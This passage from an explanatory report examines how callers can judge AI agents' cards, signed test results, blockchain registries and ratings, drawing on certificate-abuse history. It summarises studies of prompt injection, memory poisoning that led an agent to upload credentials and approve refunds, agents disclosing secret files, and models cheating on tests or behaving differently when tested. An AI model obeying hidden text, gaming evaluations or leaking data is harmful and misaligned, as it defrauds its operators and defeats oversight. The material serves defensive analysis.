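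A signature can't show that a card is honest, but a program can check the card for signs of deception before the caller relies on it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built one called SecCard. It checks that the card has the required fields, uses fixed rules to look for things like disguised characters and suspicious addresses, and then gives the main text to a separate language model, the *judge*. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that tricks it can only make it return a wrong verdict. The verdict is "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", and the caller decides what to do about it.

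SecCard looks for ten kinds of manipulation. To test the judges, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 honest cards from the internet and made ten altered versions of each, one for every kind. With the originals this gave 660 cards. The table shows the share of altered cards that the best and the worst of nine judges caught:

| Manipulation | Example for an invoicing agent | GPT-5.5 | Mistral Nemo |
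|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | A command to the reader's model to choose this agent | 100% | 52% |
| Ranking manipulation | Claims of superiority without evidence | 100% | 23% |
| Evaluator manipulation | A request that automatic checkers approve the card | 97% | 20% |
| Skill deception | "Confirm payment" as the name of a skill that does something else | 98% | 13% |
| Skill chaining | One skill reads bank details and another sends files abroad | 98% | 28% |
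| Out-of-context skills | An offer to trade cryptocurrency | 95% | 18% |
| Unicode tricks | Foreign letters that look like Latin ones | 100% | 43% |
| Context pollution | Pages of harmless text around a harmful sentence | 92% | 58% |
| URL pivot | An endpoint on a deceptive domain | 93% | 53% |
| Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory fields | 97% | 27% |
| *All 600 altered cards* | | *97.0%* | *33.7%* |

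GPT-5.5 took 4.4 seconds per card and raised a false alarm on one of the 60 honest cards (1.7%), so with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 9%. On a second set of 260 cards that another model had written from scratch, the nine judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. "SecCard" can therefore screen cards well or poorly, depending on which model the caller runs as the judge.

The judge can only find deception that shows in the text. Northfield's card describes a skill as "Matches an incoming payment to an open invoice." If Northfield never finished writing the program, that line is false, but the card is identical to one for a working skill. No judge can tell the two apart by reading, and both can carry a correct signature. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their human reviewers labelled the internet cards by content alone, and SecCard does not check whether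 a provider later does what it promises in its card. The experiments also didn't measure how many of the manipulated cards would have fooled a calling agent.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues regard signatures and screening as complementary, and illustrate this with two types of attacker. One breaks into a legitimate company's web server and replaces the company's card. A signature exposes the replacement if the company keeps its signing key elsewhere. The other publishes a deceptive card on their own domain. This attacker's signature is valid, so only the card's content or the agent's later conduct can reveal the deception.

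### True manifests and hostile text

Even if Northfield's manifest is completely true, and its agent has exactly the tools in its certificate, runs the declared model and has an honest operator, a stranger can still change what the agent does by getting it to read something.

Zhou cites Nemotron-AIQ, a dataset of recorded attacks on agents. In its undefended trials, attacks that used text to plant false information or phishing links in an agent's work succeeded every time. None of these attacks required changing the agent's tools.

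Qiao and colleagues measured how much defences help. They hid an instruction in a web page, asked an agent to summarise the page, and counted how often it obeyed the hidden text instead. One version of the text told the agent to behave differently and another told it to adopt a new role. They ran 50 trials of each with no defence, and 50 with each of four kinds of safeguard in the agent's own instructions:

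| Safeguard in the agent's instructions | Behaviour changed | Role changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| A list of things not to do | 100% | 94% |
| A warning to expect attacks | 64% | 64% |
| A strict definition of the agent's role | 0% | 36% |
| The list, with a set response to give | 4% | 0% |

The agents in the five rows had the same model and tools, so they could all have published the same A2A card, and Zhou's tool hash would have been the same for each. But the share that obeyed the hidden text ranged from none to all, depending on a few sentences that neither the card nor the tool hash covers. The test used a simple agent and fixed attack texts, so the 0% and 4% apply only to these attacks. Qiao and colleagues warn that more sophisticated attacks could still get through the better safeguards.

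The same paper describes a small example in which an agent's only special tool read files, and its instructions told it not to open sensitive ones. The agent disclosed the contents of a file of secrets in two of five trials when asked directly, and in all five when the request added that the file was perfectly safe. A manifest listing only "reads files" would have been accurate even when the agent disclosed the secrets.

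Hostile text can also stay with an agent long after it reads it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) studies OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Jin and colleagues used for their guardrail experiment, and gives three cases:

- Attackers put a false note about refunds in the agent's memory, and the agent then treated unauthorised batches of refunds as routine.
- They added their own web address to the owner's profile as a backup location. The agent later uploaded login details there. It recognised that the details were sensitive but thought that the owner had approved the destination.
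- They hid a destructive command in an otherwise harmless skill, which erased the agent's workspace.

A certificate like Zhou's would expose the third attack if someone altered the skill after the issuer hashed its code. The first two would leave the hash unchanged, because it doesn't cover memory or user profiles.

If Northfield's agent can issue refunds, a customer who gets a false note into its memory might use the note to take money, even though every signature on the manifest is still valid. Northfield can reduce the damage by having a separate program check each refund against fixed rules, as in McCann's design.

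An issuer could also test the agent against hostile text and sign the result. The payment agent would learn more from that result than from a list of tools, but it would apply only to the instructions the agent had during the test. If Northfield later replaced the safeguard in the last row of the table with the one in the second row, its agent could go from resisting nearly every attack to failing against nearly every one.

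### What an authentic score can hide

In the auditor's March test, Northfield's agent matched 970 of 1,000 payments correctly. If those payments were a random sample of the agent's work, its true accuracy would probably be between 96% and 98%. The signature proves that the auditor reported this number, but the number could still be misleading for several reasons.

The model may have seen the answers during training. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 payments came from a public collection in its training data, and that the model remembered all 600 answers. If it got 370 of the other 400 right, its total score would be 970. On new payments, however, the agent would be right only 92.5% of the time, so its error rate would be 7.5%, two and a half times the 3% measured on the test.

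A hash of the test data, like the one in AgentDID's sample credential, proves which test payments the auditor used. It doesn't show whether the model was trained on them, and perhaps only the company that trained the model knows. The auditor can write new test payments and keep them secret. Running the test inside a trusted execution environment, as Schnabl and colleagues did, also hides them from the developer. But if Northfield's agent calls a commercial model over the internet, that model's provider receives the test payments the first time the auditor uses them. An auditor who repeats the test every quarter would have to keep replacing them, which makes the scores harder to compare.

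The model may also have earned its score by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models cheating in its capability tests, and it presents its counts of these cases as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some. An auditor that overlooked such cheating would sign a score that correctly counted the passed tasks but did not accurately measure the model's skill.

Some models can tell a test from ordinary work, in which case even a careful auditor learns only how the agent behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the test result more precise but no closer to the agent's result on real invoices. Checking a random sample of finished work, as Zhou's ledger allows, avoids this problem for tasks that have a right answer. It helps less with rare events, such as attempted fraud, because the sample may not contain any.

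Finally, the test may differ from the work. The best SecCard judge is a good example, because Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested it on three sets of cards:

| Cards | Deceptive cards caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cards with attacks added | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Synthetic cards | 92.3% | No honest cards in the set |
| 310 cards found on the internet | 89.3% | 5.0% |

Somebody selling this judge as a service could get a true, signed attestation of the first row, but a customer who used the judge on cards from the internet would see about three times as many false alarms. The mix of cards also matters. The first set had ten deceptive cards for every honest one, so nearly every alarm was correct. Only 28 of the 310 internet cards were untrustworthy. The judge caught 25 of them and wrongly flagged 14 honest cards, so more than a third of its alarms were false.

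### What a signed result should state

A signed test result is useful if the payment agent's software can determine from it whether the test applies to the agent and task at hand. The result needs to include at least the system's version, its tools, the test, the conditions, the date, the issuer and an expiry date. Existing formats each cover part of this list. Zhou's certificate includes the model's exact version, the tools and the dates but no test, while AgentDID's sample credential includes the test and the score but doesn't name the model.

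For Northfield, a complete result might look like this (the format and the details are invented):

```json
{
  "issuer": "{the auditor's name and key}",
  "issued": "2026-03-16",
  "expires": "2026-09-16",
  "system": {
    "agent": "ans://v1.4.0.agents.northfield.example",
    "model": "{provider, name and exact version}",
    "instructionsHash": "{hash}",
    "toolHash": "{hash}"
  },
  "test": {
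    "task": "Match incoming payments to open invoices",
    "cases": 1000,
    "source": "Random sample of Northfield's payments in 2025",
    "dataHash": "{hash}",
    "seenInTraining": "unknown"
  },
  "conditions": {
    "attemptsPerCase": 1,
    "memory": "Empty at the start of each case",
    "humanHelp": "None"
  },
  "result": { "correct": 970, "wrongInvoice": 21, "noAnswer": 9 },
  "notTested": [
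    "Hidden instructions in customers' messages",
    "Payments above $20,000"
  ],
  "voidIf": ["New model", "New tool", "Changed instructions"]
}
```

The `instructionsHash` field exists because of results like those of Qiao and colleagues, where a few sentences determined whether an attack worked. Northfield can keep the instructions private and publish only the hash. The payment agent still can't see which instructions are in use today, so it must rely on Northfield's word or on one of the technical checks from the previous section.

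The `conditions` field records that the agent started each case with an empty memory. An agent that has been reading customers' messages for six months no longer has an empty memory, and the OpenClaw cases show that an agent's memory can change what it does with the same tools.

The result lists the agent's wrong matches and missing answers separately because they have different consequences. A missing answer means a clerk has to look at the payment, while a match to the wrong invoice may lead Northfield to chase a customer who has already paid.

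The `voidIf` list serves the same purpose as the voiding events in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, and it works only if somebody reports the change. Ordinary software can easily apply the dates and the list, so the decision isn't made by a language model that might be swayed by the wording.

Issuers have the least commercial reason to fill in `notTested`, because their paying customers want favorable results. It is also the field most relevant to the $50,000 invoice. The auditor tested no payment above $20,000, so the 970 correct matches give little information about an invoice this large, and the payment agent should ask a person to confirm it.

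## Measurements of deployed agent cards and registries

Researchers wrote or altered most of the cards in those experiments. To find out what companies actually publish, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million web domains. They received 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. ERC-8004 had more than 170,000 registered agents by May 2026, but few of those registrations describe a service that anyone could call.

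### Agent cards on the open web

The 36.1 million domains came from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two annotators read all 310 cards and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They initially disagreed about whether ten of the cards were benign or suspicious. The two categories are hard to tell apart because manipulation can look like advertising. The paper's example is a card for an agent called Einstein, which claims 94.7% accuracy and says that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for anyone looking for cryptocurrency agents.

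The survey certainly missed many cards. It checked registered domains, so it would have found a card at northfield.example but missed one at agents.northfield.example. It also missed cards behind a login or in a company's private catalogue, which may be most of them. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a software vendor's page from July 2026, describes cards as standard inside enterprise agent platforms but still rare on the open web.

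Finding only one malicious card is also weak evidence that attacks are rare. An attacker who registers northfield-invoices.example to deceive one customer does not need to make the site easy to find, and the index would not include a domain registered after March.

A second count, in Lane's *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026), covered 22,341 web hosts that were more likely to have cards. The hosts came from a catalogue of companies that offer APIs, and included developer portals and documentation sites as well as main websites. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, about 0.3% led to a card, and these cards came from 65 providers. Fifteen of those providers used a path that A2A abandoned in version 0.3 and that a current client wouldn't check.

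Lane reports that only ten of the 65 cards pass every check against version 1.0 of the protocol, and that 41 have a serious structural fault. Some of the faults are real, such as a skills field that isn't a list. But Lane also marks cards down for using the field `supportedInterfaces`, which version 1.0 requires, and for having no top-level `url`, which version 1.0 has moved into that field. So some of the 41 may be correct cards in the new format. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, by contrast, kept only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, which probably excluded working cards in the older format.

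Some companies publish a card without using A2A, so counting cards does not show how many agents use A2A. The cards of Pydantic, a software company, and Phish.in, an archive of concert recordings, point to servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Lane concludes that these companies want a standard way to describe what their software can do, and that the protocol behind it matters less to them.

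### Signatures and certificates in use

Neither survey reports how many cards are signed, so the share is unknown. Counting the cards with a `signatures` field would be easy, but a useful survey would also have to check where each signing key came from.

Neither card survey counted registrations in the Agent Name Service (ANS), and the studies of ERC-8004 cover only blockchains. A count would be fairly simple because every ANS registration goes into a transparency log. Without one, it is hard to compare certificates with blockchains in practice. The fake ratings described below were found in ERC-8004, which researchers have measured. ANS has no ratings to fake, but it could have many abandoned or look-alike registrations that these studies would have missed.

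### Registered agents and working services

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating in the ERC-8004 contracts on three blockchains: Ethereum, and the cheaper BNB Smart Chain and Base. Their data runs from the launch on each chain, in late January or early February 2026, to 13 May. They also tried to download the registration file of each of the 173,473 agents:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
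|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No pointer to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The last row comes to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. The number of working agents may be even lower. The paper's abstract describes these agents as having a "live" service, but the classification counts any service listed in the file, whether or not its address responds.

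A valid file can mean little, because a program can produce thousands of them. BNB Smart Chain has a valid-file rate of 83%, but a single description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain.

Mass registration can be legitimate, though. One account on Base registered 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses, which looks like a platform signing up its users. Reserving a number before the agent is ready is also legitimate, but the registry has no standard way to distinguish a reserved number from a working agent.

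Few of these agents have a visible link to a website either. Xiong and colleagues looked for files at the "well-known" web paths where operators can publish agent cards or evidence that they control a domain. They found such files for 1.9% of agents on Base, 1.2% on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain.

The number of registrations has grown quickly since May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 ERC-8004 identities, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites more than 550,000 agents on blockchain markets by October. These totals may include agents on other blockchains, and they don't show whether the share of working agents has changed.

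### The first 10,000 agents

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all registered within 7.7 hours on 29 January. About ten weeks later, 2,144 of them had a pointer to a file, but only 72 (0.7% of the 10,000) had one that led to readable metadata. Xiong and colleagues, by comparison, found valid files for 29% of all agents on Ethereum.

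The two results are compatible because the first 10,000 agents were unusual. Accounts rushed to register agents that day, and many did so in bulk, with up to 182 in one transaction. Ten owners held 51% of the first 10,000. Only 21% of the first 10,000 had a pointer when Liu checked, compared with 47% of all Ethereum agents by 13 May.

Whether a file can be retrieved also depends on the kind of pointer. Of the 2,144 pointers in Liu's dataset, 1,990 were web addresses, which fail if the server disappears or never had the file. Across all of Ethereum, 29% of agents stored the file inside the pointer itself, where it can't go missing. Nearly all the valid files on Ethereum could therefore belong to agents registered after the first 10,000.

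Liu accepted any readable JSON, while Xiong and colleagues also required a field that identifies the file as an ERC-8004 registration. Because Liu's test was looser, the difference in standards doesn't explain the gap. The two studies downloaded files at different times, so some web addresses may have worked for one and failed for the other.

### Ratings without customers

If the payment agent can't learn much from registration files, it might look at ratings instead. Xiong and colleagues found about 155,000 of them:

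| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee to submit one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

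There is good reason to doubt the ratings even without deciding which accounts are *Sybils*, meaning accounts that one party creates to look like many independent people. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no pointer, so a reviewer couldn't have found a service for them through the registry. Only 6.2% of Base's reviewers had ever made the type of payment used by x402, a protocol with which agents pay for individual web requests, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Some of the others may have used a free agent or paid in another way, but almost none of the ratings include evidence of that.

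The scores are also hard to compare. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of these were tagged as revenues. A program that averaged all of an agent's ratings would count revenue as customer satisfaction.

### How the study identified Sybil reviewers

Submitting a rating costs a fee, so a new account needs currency before it can review anything. Xiong and colleagues looked up the account that first sent currency to each reviewer and, if that account was also a reviewer, the account that first funded it. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. Suppose Northfield's owner opens an account, sends it currency, and uses it to fund five more accounts that praise Northfield's agent. The contract accepts the praise because none of the accounts is the agent's owner, but the shared funding connects them.

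This method's weakness is that honest people can share a source of funds. Many users get their first currency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one account. If ten of Northfield's real customers used the same exchange, the method could flag all ten as a single party. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funding sources, but they do not say whether they excluded exchange accounts, and they give no error rate. So 90.6% is the share of Base's reviewers whose money can be traced to a shared source, and the share who are fake could be considerably lower.

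The few ratings that cite a payment raise the same doubt. On Base, 770 ratings include a claimed proof of payment, and the study flags 713 of them. It treats this as a sign that anyone can fill in the field with invented data. However, its appendix reports that 669 of the proofs contain a payment number that matches a real transaction. At least 612 of those 669 ratings must have been flagged, since only 57 of the 770 were not. Some of these reviewers could be paying customers whom the method wrongly flagged. Others could be operators who paid their own agents, or people who copied the number from somebody else's payment.

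The method can miss fakes too. An operator who funds each account from a different exchange would leave no shared source. Excluding smart contracts also excludes some suspicious groups, including one on Base that Xiong and colleagues found by other means. Its operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. After that, 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

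On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who together wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. They rated 312 agents and gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases. This repetition is stronger evidence of coordination than the shared funding alone, because 20 independent customers would be very unlikely to give the same score so often.

Fake ratings affected Ethereum and Base differently. On Ethereum, they seem to have targeted agents that offer a service. Among such agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 15.9 points. On Base, the median change for all agents with both kinds of ratings was close to zero. Most of the flagged ratings there gave a reputation to agents that had no other ratings.

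### What it costs to change a score

A single extreme rating can move an average to any value, as explained earlier. Xiong and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the contract capped every rating at 100. To raise an agent with *n* ratings and a mean of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker would then need

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. For example, an agent with four ratings and a mean of 80 needs 4 × 10 / 10 = 4 perfect ratings to reach 90. On Ethereum that would cost about $0.22.

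The median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90, so the median cost of the attack is the fee for one rating. This figure doesn't include the cost of setting up a new account and assumes that the caller counts every reviewer's ratings.

For now, most of these attacks would gain an attacker little. Among the agents on Base with payments the study could identify, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. But the fee doesn't rise with the value at stake, so an attacker targeting Northfield's $50,000 would pay the same few cents. The study did not examine whether anyone had lost money because of a false rating.

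### The missing validation registry

ERC-8004's third contract, for independent checks of an agent's work, might provide better evidence than ratings. However, Xiong and colleagues had not found it on the main networks by 13 May. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), a developer's guide last updated in April, lists it as running only on test networks.

The validation contract may still be missing from the main networks. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that the official ERC-8004 project had added the company's blockchain in June, but the announcement named only the identity and reputation contracts. The validation contract could still have been deployed later or on another chain. AgentChain's developers, however, report in Ethereum's discussion thread on the standard that they have connected their dispute system to the contract and tried the connection on a test network.

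### Proposed changes to ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from search results.
- Give each rating tag a unit and a permitted range.
- Replace the plain average with a median or something similar, and limit how much one reviewer can count. (One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.)
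- Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Make ratings cost more as their influence grows, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.
- Provide a standard filter that groups reviewers by their source of funds or by a verified identity.

The first two would be fairly easy to adopt and would clean up much of the data. One developer in the Ethereum thread has already deployed separate contracts on Base that attach a hash of the scoring rules to every rating, so readers can tell which scores are comparable.

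The other changes would help less than they seem to. A median resists manipulation only when most ratings are honest, and the average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings. If an agent has four honest ratings, an attacker can control the median by adding five false ones, for about 1.4 cents. A payment requirement would stop people from rating agents they had never paid, but an operator could pay its own agent and get most of the money back. A filter based on funding would repeat any errors in the study, and could discard ratings from honest customers who use the same exchange.

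Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the team behind the standard and revised the paper after hearing back. The paper does not report what the team said or whether the team plans to change anything.

### AgentValve and limits on trust

In *AgentValve*, Zhang and colleagues propose a different defence against fake reviewers. It judges an agent by how much money agents the payer trusts have been willing to risk on it, rather than by its ratings. Each agent gives others a limited amount of trust, measured in money, and a payment can go ahead only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the seller.

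Suppose the paying company has never dealt with Northfield but knows two firms that have:

paying company → ($30,000) → freight firm → ($40,000) → Northfield

paying company → ($25,000) → steel supplier → ($20,000) → Northfield

Each path can support only as much as its smallest link, which is $30,000 for the first and $20,000 for the second. Together they exactly cover the $50,000 invoice. A smart contract checks the paths, sends the payment and reserves the trust it used, so that nobody else can rely on the same amount meanwhile. If the paying company is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link of $50,000 to Northfield. If the company reports fraud, the reserved trust is permanently lost. The freight firm's link to Northfield would fall to $10,000, and the paying company's link to the freight firm would fall to zero.

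This makes fake accounts much less useful. A stranger could create 10,000 agents that claim to trust one another with millions, but a payment from an honest company has to cross a link from an honest agent to one of the fakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that

money at risk ≤ total trust from honest agents to dishonest ones

If honest agents have given the stranger's whole group only $500 of trust, they can have at most $500 at risk with that group at any time. A new seller can buy a first link from a trusted starting account for one non-refundable dollar per dollar of trust.

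A dishonest *buyer* could also make payments and then report fraud to destroy the trust between honest firms. AgentValve limits this damage by restricting each path to at most *L* links. An attacker who has paid honest sellers a total of *P* can then destroy at most (*L* − 1)*P* of trust between honest agents. With a limit of four links, $100 of real purchases could destroy up to $300 of trust.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a local copy of Ethereum's software, with a network built from real transactions and simulated attacks. With up to 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed within the limit. It cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to approve a typical payment.

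The limit depends on honest agents being careful about whom they trust. A seller could deliver good work for a year, until satisfied customers trust it with a total of $50,000, and then take that amount and deliver nothing. The proof would still hold, because those customers chose to trust the seller with that much. Somebody also has to select the starting accounts, which Zhang and colleagues assume are honest. Relying on someone to select them brings back some of the central authority that ERC-8004 was meant to avoid.

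The system also makes it hard for honest newcomers to start. If Northfield had no earlier customers, it would need to buy $50,000 of trust before it could receive its first $50,000 payment. It would have to begin with small orders, or the paying company would itself have to verify Northfield and pay outside the system.

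## What earlier certificate systems showed about conduct

Attestation for AI agents is too new to have much of a record, but websites and software publishers have used certificates for about thirty years. The best-studied failures involved bad conduct by people using valid signatures.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certification authority that browsers around the world trusted. In 2011 an intruder used its servers to issue false certificates. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the report of the security company that investigated, gives the sequence:

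- **17 June:** The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers.
- **1 July:** By tunnelling through other machines, the intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the certificate servers.
- **10 July:** The intruder issues the first false certificate.
- **19 July:** A routine test starts working again after a fault and finds certificates that are missing from the office records. Staff revoke the ones they find, and by the end of the month they think the attack is over.
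- **28 August:** A Gmail user in Iran reports a warning from the Chrome browser. The next day DigiNotar revokes a false certificate that covers Google's subdomains.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module, so the intruder probably never copied them. Staff activated each key with a smartcard. The servers were signing revocation lists automatically, so some keys evidently stayed active. An intruder who controlled a server with an active key could have the module sign a certificate too.

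Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more, because the servers kept their own logs and the intruder had tampered with those logs. A false certificate could also have the same serial number and dates as a real one, so nobody could safely rely on any certificate from the affected servers.

Meanwhile, attackers were using the Google certificate to intercept traffic. Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, queried DigiNotar's status service about it. DigiNotar hadn't revoked the certificate because it didn't know the certificate existed. On 1 September it changed the service to approve only certificates in its own records. An issuer of agent credentials could apply this rule from the start.

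Chrome caught the false certificate because it had a built-in check on which certificates Google's own sites use. Software that checked only the certificate chain would have accepted it. A payment agent that received Northfield's key with the supply contract has the same protection that Chrome had.

### Public logs of certificates

The web's main response to such attacks is Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which work much like the ANS log, and each log's operator signs a promise to publish it, usually within a day. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018. Google could now find a false certificate for its domain in a day or so, whereas the DigiNotar certificate came to light seven weeks after the intruder began issuing certificates.

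Certificate Transparency logs expose a false certificate only if the domain's owner checks them for it. They protect only callers whose software requires a log's signed promise to record the certificate, which the standard connection libraries of Python and Go don't require by default.

Agent credentials could use a similar log. In AgentDID, for example, a thief with an issuer's key could sign a false credential that only the agent's callers would see. But a log would help less with test results than with domain names, because Google can recognise a certificate it never ordered, while an entry reporting 970 correct matches looks the same whether or not the auditor ran the test.

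### Signed malware

Software publishers sign their programs with certificates that authorities issue after checking the publisher's identity. Windows displays the publisher's name when a signed program asks for extra privileges, and some antivirus products examine signed files less closely.

In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras searched antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers for signed malware. They counted a file only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, which left 189 correctly signed files and 111 certificates. To work out how attackers had obtained each certificate, the researchers checked what else it had signed. A certificate that had also signed harmless programs probably belonged to an honest publisher whose key someone had stolen. If it had signed only malware, the attacker had probably applied for it. The researchers also used company directories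 to help determine whether the name on such a certificate belonged to a real firm.

| How the attacker got a valid signature | Certificates | Share revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Stole a publisher's key | 72 | 15.3% |
| Applied in the name of a real company | 22 | 40.9% |
| Applied through a shell company | 5 | 80.0% |
| Infected a developer's machine, so that the developer signed the malware | 3 | Not given |
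| Unknown | 9 | Not given |

The authorities had revoked 27 of the 111 certificates. One likely reason they revoked so few of those with stolen keys is that revocation can also invalidate the honest publisher's programs. Many victims also don't know about the theft. Five of the eight publishers who answered Kim and colleagues had been unaware of the abuse.

Expiry doesn't solve the problem, because a program with a trusted timestamp stays valid after its certificate expires. Revocation can also fail, because it takes effect from a date that the authority chooses. For seven of the 27 certificates, that date was later than the malware's timestamp, so the malware stayed valid. *The Broken Shield*, a follow-up study by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, also found that news of revocations did not reach some computers. Agents have an advantage over installed programs, which may run for years, because a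 caller can recheck an agent's certificate at every use and refuse an expired one.

Kim and colleagues also copied signatures from other programs onto five samples of ransomware. The signatures didn't match the files, so a proper check would have rejected them. 34 antivirus products missed at least one altered file after detecting the original. A language model that processes an agent card with a `signatures` field could also treat an invalid signature as valid, which is another reason to leave signature checks to ordinary software.

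### Criminals who apply for certificates

The abuse has continued on a larger scale. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 11,797 certificates from public authorities that were used to sign malware, based on malicious files collected up to 2024. The authorities had revoked 17.6% of them, compared with 24% in the 2017 study. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the newer study counted a file as malicious if as few as three antivirus products flagged it.

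Revocation may no longer be possible for 39% of the abused certificates that remain unrevoked. Windows expects the intermediate authority that issued a certificate to also sign its revocation. If that authority's certificate has expired, or the company running it has closed, it may be impossible to produce a revocation that Windows will accept.

Zhao and colleagues found little abuse of certificates from Microsoft and suggested that the company's prevention might be especially effective. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that a criminal group later obtained more than 1,000 certificates from the company's own signing service, through hundreds of cloud accounts and subscriptions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities. It charged other criminals $5,000 to $9,000 to sign malware disguised as programs such as Microsoft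 Teams. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues had already investigated four leading sellers in this trade in *Issued for Abuse* (2018).

Fox Tempest's certificates were short-lived. This would have limited someone who had copied one key, but it did much less against a group that could keep ordering new certificates. Microsoft revoked the certificates and disrupted the service in May 2026.

A criminal who passes an identity check could sign agent manifests in the same way, and would probably be harder to catch. Antivirus companies can examine the code in a signed file, yet the malware that Zhao and colleagues studied went undetected for an average of 51 days after signing. An agent's code, however, stays on its operator's server, and the operator can behave well for months before cheating anyone.

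### Trust seals and adverse selection

Code-signing certificates are meant only to identify the publisher, but online trust seals suggested something about a website's conduct. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal, which Microsoft and eBay displayed, and many visitors took it as a general sign of honesty.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically and had Edelman on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor entered a fresh e-mail address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for BBBOnLine's privacy seal, which had stricter requirements.

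| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show when a seal should raise a visitor's trust. Write *s* for "has the seal" and *t* for "is trustworthy". Then

P(*t* | *s*) > P(*t*) only if P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*)

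A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites have it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor with no other information should have trusted a site *less* on seeing it.

The cause is *adverse selection*, in which the applicants with the most to hide also have the most to gain. Suppose a seal for invoicing agents costs $2,000 and the issuer checks almost nothing. Northfield's customers already know the company, so it doesn't apply, because the seal would add only $1,000 to its profit. An honest newcomer would gain $3,000 and a fraudster $20,000, so both apply.

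Raising the fee to $5,000 would deter the newcomer but not the fraudster. A check that catches 19 out of 20 fraudsters works better. If the issuer keeps the $2,000 fee even when it rejects an applicant, a fraudster's average gain of $1,000 no longer covers it, while the newcomer still applies.

TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, that two of the untrustworthy sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a third had been on its list by mistake. TRUSTe's rules also didn't restrict adware or the amount of e-mail a site sent, so some of the 50 bad sites may have kept every rule. That is a better defence of TRUSTe's honesty than of the seal's usefulness to visitors. TRUSTe's members might have done worse because complicated sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, but they still did worse when Edelman compared only sites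 with downloads or sign-up forms.

The problem also grew over time. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 were later rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and worse sites then benefited from it. A new seal for agents could deteriorate in the same way if well-known companies joined first.

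Agent operators would also pay their own auditors, as websites paid TRUSTe. But a signed test result that includes what the auditor tested gives callers more information than a seal did.

### Phishing sites with valid certificates

Phishing sites imitate a real company's pages to steal passwords or money. Digital Transactions' *Phishing Gets Even Fishier As Online Criminals Turn a Security Protocol* reports industry figures, apparently from 2020, showing that 77.6% of phishing sites used HTTPS, up from about 55% a year earlier.

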